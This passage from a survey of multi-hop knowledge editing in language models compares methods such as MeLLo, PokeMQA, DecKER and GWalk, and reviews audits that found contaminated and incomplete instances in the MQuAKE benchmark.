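Gu and colleagues argued that MeLLo gives the model too many tasks in one prompt. In their method, PokeMQA, the model still produces the subquestions, but a separate detector, made of two small trained networks, decides which edit applies, if any. The first network compares the subquestion with every edit and discards most of them. The second reads each remaining edit together with the subquestion and picks the best match. The model then answers from that edit, or from its own knowledge if the detector found none. PokeMQA also looks up the question's main entity in Wikidata and adds a short description, such as "Messi, a human", to help with the first subquestion.

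They also introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the recorded chain. The table gives multi-hop accuracy, then hop-wise accuracy, in percent, on the 2023 version of MQuAKE-CF-3K.

| Base model | Method | CF-3K, k=1 | MQuAKE-T, k=1 | MQuAKE-T, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | MeLLo | 33.6 / 9.9 | 97.7 / 0.2 | 62.6 / 4.0 |
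| LLaMA-2-7B | PokeMQA | 44.1 / 30.6 | 75.4 / 60.4 | 74.4 / 60.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 57.4 / 28.8 | 88.1 / 52.8 | 74.6 / 53.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | PokeMQA | 67.3 / 56.4 | 77.0 / 68.1 | 78.2 / 67.9 |

With LLaMA-2, MeLLo gets 97.7% of the MQuAKE-T answers right but follows the right path in only 0.2% of cases. One of Gu and colleagues' examples, from GPT-3.5, shows how this can happen. The question is who the head of state is in the band Buckcherry's country of origin. The model generates a subquestion about the country and answers the United States. MeLLo then retrieves the edit that the American head of state is Joe Biden. The model detects no contradiction, but it still gives Joe Biden as the answer to the subquestion about the country, and stops. At *k* = 1 on MQuAKE-T, the memory holds a single edit, so every subquestion retrieves it. A model that just repeated the edit's object would be right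 whenever the edited fact comes last in the chain.

High scores at *k* = 1 are therefore weak evidence that a model combined any facts. Hop-wise accuracy can understate performance by rejecting a correct reasoning path that uses another name for an entity, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 97 points.

### Edits that the subquestions miss

A better detector doesn't help if the model never generates the subquestion that an edit answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, call this "edit skipping". For example, if an edit changes the US president and the question is where the First Lady was born, the model may generate the subquestion "Who is the First Lady?", which combines two hops and may miss the edit. The model can also miss an edit by splitting a question too finely, such as when an edit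 places Los Angeles in Asia and the model generates a subquestion about which state Los Angeles is in.

The IRAKE method searches the list of edits before the model writes a subquestion. It finds the three edits closest to the whole question, and the model chooses the one most likely to help. IRAKE then shows the model the question that this edit answers, to guide the wording of the next subquestion. It also shows the solution to a similar question, taken from a library of 500 solved cases from MQuAKE-CF, which is also the source of the test questions. If the guidance leads to no edit, IRAKE goes back and tries again without the guidance.

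Liu and colleagues tested IRAKE on MQuAKE-2002, a subset of 2,002 instances without conflicting edits. With LLaMA-3-8B and all edits in the list, it scored 55.2%, which fell to 42.1% without the guidance from edits. Removing the solved cases lowered the score by less than four points. Showing the model the edited fact instead of the question lowered it to 50.2%, perhaps because a false statement in the prompt interferes with the model's answers.

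Comparing base models suggests the same thing. GPT-4o-mini selected 62.6% of the needed edits in the first search, compared with 55.8% for LLaMA-3-8B, but its overall score was lower, at 46.8%. It also produced more remarks questioning the facts, 335 compared with 279. One such remark was a question about whether Angri, a town in Italy, is really the capital of the United Kingdom. This is a correlation across three models, and Liu and colleagues offer it only as a possible reason.

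### Planning before the edits appear

*Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied this disruption by running several methods with Llama-3.1-8B on 300 questions, first with the original facts in the list and then with the edited ones. MeLLo's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 6.0% and PokeMQA's from 69.7% to 13.3%. In one PokeMQA run, the model generated the correct new answer, followed by a statement that the edited fact it had started from was untrue. The comparison probably overstates the harm from conflicting facts. When the list holds true facts, a failed retrieval often does no harm, because the model would give the same answer anyway.

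The DecKER method has the model write the whole reasoning chain with blanks before it sees any edit. For a question about the occupation of the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters*, the chain is roughly: the author is [1], the spouse of [1] is [2], and the occupation of [2] is the answer. The model also notes what type of thing belongs in each blank. DecKER then fills the blanks in order. It uses the closest edit if that edit's retrieval score is high and well above the second-highest score, and rejects it if neither is true. If only one is true, the model decides whether to use the edit. When no edit applies, the model fills the blank itself.

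DecKER's accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 47.3% in the same experiment. The next table compares the methods across base models, in percent, with all edits in the list. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the last three come from Wang and colleagues, who used the corrected MQuAKE-CF-3K.

| Base model | Data | MeLLo | PokeMQA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | MQuAKE-2002 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 55.2 (IRAKE) |
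| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | MQuAKE-2002 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 50.5 (IRAKE) |
| GPT-4o-mini | MQuAKE-2002 | 17.2 | 34.7 | 46.8 (IRAKE) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CF-3K, v2 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 57.8 (DecKER) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CF-3K, v2 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 42.1 (DecKER) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CF-3K, v2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 50.8 (DecKER) |

In the table, MeLLo does worse with both Qwen models than with GPT-J, which is several years older, although Zhong and colleagues expected it to work especially well with strong models that follow instructions easily. Part of the reason may be the prompt, which Zhong and colleagues wrote for older models and Wang and colleagues had to adapt to a chat format.

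Simon and Ewetz, in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, looked at a simpler failure, in which the model finds the right relations but puts them in the wrong order. Their method, CHECK, borrows type checking from programming. It treats each relation as a function that takes a person, place or thing and returns one. The penalty for a chain is the number of places where the output type of one relation doesn't match the input type of the next:

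$$A = \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[T_i^{\text{out}} \neq T_{i+1}^{\text{in}}\right]$$

In the WALL-E question, "creator" leads from a thing to a person, "employer" from a person to a thing, and "headquarters" from a thing to a place. This order has no penalty. If the model lists "employer" first and "creator" second, "creator" leads to a person but "headquarters" must start from a thing, so the penalty is 1. CHECK looks for the reordering with no penalty that moves the fewest relations. If there is none, it has the model generate a new chain with more randomness. CHECK can't distinguish the spouse of someone's child from the child of someone's spouse, because both relations lead from a person to a person.

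With GPT-J on MQuAKE-CF-3K, CHECK scored 42.3% and MeLLo 15.0% when a question counted as correct if any of its three phrasings was answered correctly. When Simon and Ewetz scored each phrasing separately, CHECK fell to 29.6% and MeLLo to 6.9%.

### Training a model to use edits in its prompt

The highest score comes from Reason-KE, which Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B once to handle whatever edits appear in its prompt, so the edits themselves are not stored in the weights. The model learns to restate the edits, decide which are relevant, apply or ignore them, and then reason to an answer in a single pass. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote the training examples from MQuAKE-CF, the dataset from which Zhong and colleagues drew the test set.

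Reason-KE averaged 90.2% across tests with no irrelevant edits and tests with two different levels of irrelevant edits. MeLLo averaged 38.7% in the same tests, even though it used DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger base model. Without irrelevant edits, this version of MeLLo answered 80.9% of two-hop questions but only 9.3% of four-hop questions.

Reason-KE's 90.2% isn't comparable with the scores for a full list, because its prompt contains the needed edits and at most a few irrelevant ones. The model never has to find the needed edits among thousands. The training does help the model ignore irrelevant edits. A version trained to give only the answer, without the reasoning, scored 92.0% with no irrelevant edits and 38.4% with the highest number of them.

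Wu and colleagues also found that in 1,852 of the 3,000 test instances, the final answer is the object of one of the edits. Reason-KE's accuracy on these instances fell only from 97.1% to 96.7% when they added irrelevant edits. They take this as proof that the model doesn't just copy answers from the edits. But their overall scores imply that accuracy fell from about 89% to 73% on the other 1,148 instances, where the answer isn't in the prompt.

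### Is this editing?

MeLLo leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged. Without the list of edits, a model that named Boris Johnson as prime minister would still name him. Liu and colleagues class such methods as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up text and adds it to the prompt. Zhong and colleagues' formal definition of editing covers an unchanged model with such a list. But they write that a desirable method should enable the model "to internally use the edits", which MeLLo does not do.

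The practical argument for keeping edits in a memory is that an engineer can add or remove them at any time, and that the method works with closed models, whose weights only the developer can access. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't damage the model's other abilities that way, but an irrelevant edit can still corrupt an answer if the model wrongly accepts it.

Where the new fact is stored may not matter to a company that runs its own question-answering service, but it matters more to a developer who releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the list of edits. Gu and colleagues warn that memory-based editing is very vulnerable to attackers who insert their own entries.

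## Audits of the data and objections to the test

When a tester applies the edits of many instances at once, one instance's edit can make another instance's recorded answer wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that this affects a third of the 2023 version of MQuAKE-CF-3K when all its edits are applied. The first author, Shaochen Zhong of Rice University, is a different person from Zexuan Zhong, who worked on MQuAKE. The errors matter a great deal for methods that keep thousands of edits in a memory, but much less for the finding that weight editors fail on multi-hop questions.

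### How one instance spoils another

Helsinki is an intermediate answer in two of the instances. In the first, the question is who created the official language of the city where Matti Vanhanen, a Finnish politician, worked. The edit makes Black Speech, a language from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, the official language of Helsinki, so the recorded answer is Tolkien. In the second, the question is who created the official language of the city where Housemarque, a games company, has its headquarters. The edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the recorded answer is Shakespeare.

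Each answer is right as long as the other instance's edit is absent. When both edits apply, the language of Helsinki is Black Speech in the Housemarque question too, so the second answer should also be Tolkien. A model that applies both edits is therefore marked wrong on that question, but can be marked right if it misses the Helsinki edit. The auditors call this contamination, though they don't mean that test data leaked into training.

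They counted the contaminated instances in MQuAKE-CF-3K for several values of *k*, with one random draw of edited instances for each:

| Instances edited (*k*) | Contaminated, among the edited | Contaminated, among the unedited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 | 2,013 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 1,772 |
| 2,000 | 619 | 910 |
| 3,000 | 998 | 0 |

Their headline claim is that "up to 33% or 76%" of MQuAKE's questions and answers are corrupt. The 33% refers to the 998 instances in the last row. The 76% comes from MQuAKE-T, where the edits for 100 instances contaminate 1,421 of the 1,868, but only if the tester also scores the unedited instances against their old answers. The original protocol scores only the edited instances, and among those the auditors found only one conflict in MQuAKE-T, even with all 1,868 edited.

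The 76% figure is also weak evidence of wrong labels. Many instances of MQuAKE-T share an edit, so applying one instance's edit usually also applies the edit of many others. The old answers for those other instances become wrong, but the new answers recorded in the dataset should mostly be correct.

Another error is that all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain in 672 of the 3,000 instances. For example, one chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion, but the questions are only about Mohler's religion. If an edit changes Mohler's employer, even a model that uses the edit perfectly has no reason to answer with the new employer's religion. The count is approximate because the auditors' program looked for synonyms of each relation, and their lists could not include every wording. The same check flagged 2,830 instances in the full MQuAKE-CF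 and 233 in MQuAKE-T.

The remaining errors are few. MQuAKE-CF-3K has four duplicates and three instances whose edits contradict each other. One changes the producer of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo, and the other two change it to Fiat.

### Repairs of the data

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, had already found and removed the 998 conflicting instances, leaving a subset called MQuAKE-2002. With GPT-3.5 and all edits in the list, MeLLo scored 20.0% on the original 3,000 instances and 25.1% on the subset. Their own method, DeepEdit, rose from 38.0% to 53.7%; it has the model check each reasoning step against four constraints. Chains in the subset also average 2.7 hops instead of 3.0, so correct labels may not account for the whole increase.

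In September 2024, after Shaochen Zhong had reported the problem to them, the MQuAKE authors released v2. They drew a new set of 3,000 instances in which, with every edit in force, each subject and relation has only one object. The auditors confirmed that this removes the conflicts between edited instances, but they had four objections:

- With 1,000 instances edited, 1,591 of the unedited ones are still contaminated.
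- The questions of 633 instances still leave out a step, and there are 17 duplicates.
- The three chain lengths no longer have 1,000 instances each.
- The full MQuAKE-CF and MQuAKE-T remain uncorrected.

The first objection matters only if the tester scores unedited instances. The auditors consider such scoring essential, because a method can do well on edited instances by applying edits too freely, and a deployed model is asked about far more unedited facts than edited ones. That is a fair criticism of the protocol, but v2 works as intended under the original rules.

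The auditors' own version keeps nearly all the instances. They had the language model Llama-3.1-405B rewrite every question, and they dealt with contamination by masking. Before each question, a program removes any edit from another instance that would change a step not edited in the current instance. Before the Housemarque question, for example, it would remove the edit about Helsinki's language. It removes at most one edit per hop, so the list of edits barely shrinks.

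Masking doesn't work for methods that edit a model's weights, because they can't remove a single edit for one question. For these methods, the auditors selected 6,334 instances from MQuAKE-CF whose edits do not conflict even when all are applied together. This set is easier in one respect, because 69% of its questions have only two hops.

### Rescoring with GWalk

The auditors also built a memory-based method, GWalk, which stores edits as triples in a graph instead of as sentences. The language model first splits the question into a subject and a sequence of relations. For a question about the official language of Karl Alvarez's country of citizenship, the subject is Karl Alvarez and the relations are "citizenship" and "official language".

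For each relation, GWalk searches the graph for a subject with a similar enough embedding, then for a similar enough relation attached to that subject. If it finds both, it uses the object of that edit as the answer. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge. The answer then becomes the subject for the next relation.

GWalk avoids some of MeLLo's retrieval errors. For a subquestion about Twitter's chief executive, MeLLo retrieved an edit that put Steve Jobs in charge of CBS. GWalk had to match Twitter first, so it found the edit naming Parag Agrawal.

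The next table gives Vicuna-7B's scores in percent. The MQuAKE-CF-3K score covers all 3,000 instances, of which 1,000 are edited. In MQuAKE-T, all instances are edited.

| Method | CF-3K, 2023 | CF-3K, v2 | CF-3K, auditors' version | MQuAKE-T, 2023 | MQuAKE-T, auditors' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.63 | 30.84 | 44.37 |
| GWalk | 36.07 | 41.0 | 57.37 | 46.41 | 54.88 |

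GWalk leads on every version, but its lead on MQuAKE-CF-3K grows from 22 to 43 points once the data are corrected. MeLLo's score there hardly changes because it gets most questions wrong for reasons other than the faulty labels. The errors therefore made the differences between methods look smaller by lowering the better method's score most.

Correct labels can't easily explain all of GWalk's improvement, though. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B and all 3,000 instances edited, removing the conflicts raised GWalk's accuracy from 39.6% to 71.4%, or 954 more correct answers. Masking should affect only the 998 contaminated instances. To gain that many from these alone, GWalk would have to go from getting almost all of them wrong to getting almost all of them right, though it gets at most 59% of the other instances right. Some other difference between the two versions probably makes the questions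 easier.

The auditors also suspect that several methods benefit from data that overlap with the test. PokeMQA trained its detector on the 6,218 instances of MQuAKE-CF outside MQuAKE-CF-3K, and the two sets use the same 37 relations. RAE and GLAME look up facts in Wikidata, the source of the benchmark.

The auditors say that the size of any advantage "remains to be confirmed", but one of their results supports the suspicion. On the 6,334-instance set with Vicuna, PokeMQA answered 30.8% of the edited instances in the training part and 3.3% of those in the test part. GWalk, which needs no training, scored 62.1% and 44.6%, so the test part is harder, but not by enough to explain PokeMQA's drop. Reason-KE and IRAKE also drew training examples or solved cases from MQuAKE-CF, so the same doubt applies to them.

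### Does the main result survive?

The main result is that GPT-J's multi-hop accuracy falls from 40.5% to 7.4% after editing with ROME. Both scores come from *k* = 1, where no other instance's edits are present, so such edits cannot contaminate the result.

Incomplete questions affect the results at *k* = 1. The comparison with the unedited model isn't entirely fair, even though both models faced the same phrasings. If Mohler and his employer share a religion, the unedited model can answer with Mohler's own religion and be right, but the same answer is wrong after an edit to the employer.

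In the worst case, GPT-J would have answered all 633 incomplete questions correctly before editing and incorrectly afterwards. Excluding them would then leave it with scores of about 25% before and 9% after, which is still a large drop. With chain-of-thought prompting, the same assumption would eliminate ROME's drop, with about 23% before and 25% after. The incomplete questions probably had a much smaller effect, since rewriting the questions raised GWalk's scores by only four to six points.

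Results on the cleaned sets support the same conclusion. In the DeepEdit experiments, LLaMA-2 edited with MEND or MEMIT scored below 9% on MQuAKE-2002. On the auditors' 6,334 instances, MEND scored between 7% and 13% with three different models. ROME scored below 1%, even when 100 instances were edited and most of the scored instances were not. ROME's low score looks like general damage from too many edits, which is a different failure from the one at *k* = 1.

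### Scoring, shortcuts and old news

Counting an instance as correct when the model answers just one of three phrasings correctly raises every method's score, but by different amounts. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, recorded how many phrasings each edited model got right. GPT-J edited with ROME answered at least one correctly in 8.9% of instances and all three in 4.6%. Its average accuracy across phrasings was 6.8%, so the rule adds about two points. It adds more for some memory-based methods, including almost 13 points for CHECK. The rule can't explain why weight editors score low, since it raises their scores.

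Ju and colleagues were mainly interested in shortcuts. A model trained on text that often mentions the next Olympic Games and Asia together may answer "Asia" to a question about the host continent without working out the host country. If so, it still answers "Asia" after an edit moves the Games from Japan to France. In more than two-thirds of the MQuAKE-CF-3K chains, the first and last entities appear together somewhere in Wikipedia. "Fanta" and "Atlanta", where Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters, appear together more than 25,000 times.

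They attribute about 20% of the failures to such shortcuts. The figure ranges from 15% to 24% of instances across two models and three editing methods. An instance counts if at least one phrasing failed this way. In 39% to 58% of instances, failures came neither from shortcuts nor from a failure on a single fact, so shortcuts are a partial explanation at best. Shortcut failures are still errors by the edited model, because a user who is told "Asia" gets a wrong answer whatever the cause. Shortcuts probably also inflate the unedited model's score.

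MQuAKE-T is less useful for testing recent models because its new facts date from 2023 at the latest. A recent model may already give the new answer, such as Rishi Sunak, before it is edited. MQuAKE left Vicuna out of its weight-editing tests for this reason, but reported MeLLo's scores with Vicuna on the same data.

One result in the audit suggests that Qwen2.5-7B may have already known the newer facts. With 500 instances edited, GWalk used with Qwen answered 85% of the edited instances correctly and only 44% of the unedited ones, where the outdated answer counts as correct. However, edited instances are also easier because the list supplies one of the facts. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) recommends edits based on events after a model's training data end. A tester could build such a set from newer copies of Wikidata, but would have to do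 it again for each generation of models.

The corrected versions all cover only facts that fit a triple. The auditors give the example of a question about which actor in a Marvel film has a first and last name that start with the same letter. A database is unlikely to have a relation for that, and without one GWalk would have nothing to look up. The auditors note that almost all work on multi-hop editing has this limitation.

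### What does a false edit imply?

A deeper objection is that the right answer to a multi-hop question is unclear when the edited fact is false. Hase and colleagues ask what should follow if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. For more drastic edits, such as one saying the moon is made of cheese, people can't list the consequences. Philosophers have worked on this problem, known as belief revision, for decades without agreeing on a solution.

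MQuAKE avoids part of the problem with its rule that unedited facts stay as they are, but this rule is only a convention. A model could reasonably infer that a James Watt who created *WALL-E* never worked at the University of Glasgow, and MQuAKE would mark it wrong. The objection is much weaker for MQuAKE-T, where the edits are real events and the other facts in the chain are mostly still true.

Hase and colleagues also built a test that avoids this difficulty. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For instance, a degree in architecture makes it likely that someone is an architect. A Bayesian model of the same data gives the exact probability each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these. Edits therefore fail to carry over even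 when the right answer is clear, which makes it hard to blame MQuAKE's results on its strange worlds.

Their other complaint, which applies fully to MQuAKE-CF, is that almost all tests of editing replace a true answer with a false one, even though the practical purpose of editing is to correct errors. Earlier work found that correcting errors is harder. MQuAKE-CF contains only facts that GPT-J already got right, so none of its edits corrects an error.

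### Other benchmarks

RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, covers more kinds of consequence than MQuAKE, but its chains have two hops and it applies one edit at a time. The auditors ran several methods on it with Llama-2-7B. ROME scored between 16% and 50% across the subsets, MeLLo between 40% and 80%, and GWalk between 76% and 88%. The methods rank in the same order as on MQuAKE, though ROME scores much higher on RippleEdits.

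The detailed results fit less well with the idea that weight edits fail on later hops. For popular subjects, ROME scored 37.4% when the edited fact came first and 16.2% when it came second. But it scored higher when the edited fact came second for both recent facts (50.0% vs. 47.8%) and randomly chosen facts (49.5% vs. 35.5%).

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generate the consequences of edits automatically. A program finds patterns in a database, such as that spouses usually share a citizenship, and a language model writes questions from them. If an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, the correct answer for her husband's nationality in this benchmark should also become Australian, while MQuAKE's rule would leave him British. The two benchmarks require different answers to the same question, which is the ambiguity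 that Hase and colleagues describe.

The results are also weak evidence. The largest gap between scores on direct edits and scores on their consequences is 24 points on a measure of word overlap, for a fine-tuned GPT-2. All the models tested were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. On the items from MQuAKE-T, ROME and fine-tuning produced no exact matches even for the edits themselves, so there were no successful edits whose consequences could be tested. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, did better on the consequences than on the edits.

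Other researchers have questioned the single-fact scores that make the multi-hop failures look surprising. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used edits to correct models' wrong answers to questions. Six methods succeeded on average 38.5% of the time with Llama-2-7B, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. HalluEditBench, another benchmark from 2025, also starts from false statements that models actually make. Methods' scores on older tests were a poor guide to how well they corrected the false statements in it.

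Yang and colleagues traced most of the difference to scoring. Earlier tests often gave the model the first words of the correct answer while it produced the rest, and cut off its reply at the correct answer's length. A model could therefore recover from an early mistake, or add nonsense after the right name, without losing credit. Under realistic scoring, ROME's success on CounterFact fell from 97–100% to 84–88% in three models. If MQuAKE's scores for recalling edits are inflated by a similar amount, the gap between those scores and its multi-hop scores is slightly narrower than reported but still very wide.

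Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that edited models can fail even on prompts that need no second hop. They edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French, then had them complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still produced "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed in this way on four datasets, and success also dropped sharply when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

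In their explanation, an edit ties the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" and largely ignores the words in between. Language models often handle negation poorly even without edits, so the unfinished sentence alone would be weak evidence. The true-or-false test is stronger evidence. The explanation also fits He and colleagues' finding that an edited GPT-J often gives the new object instead of the correct answer.
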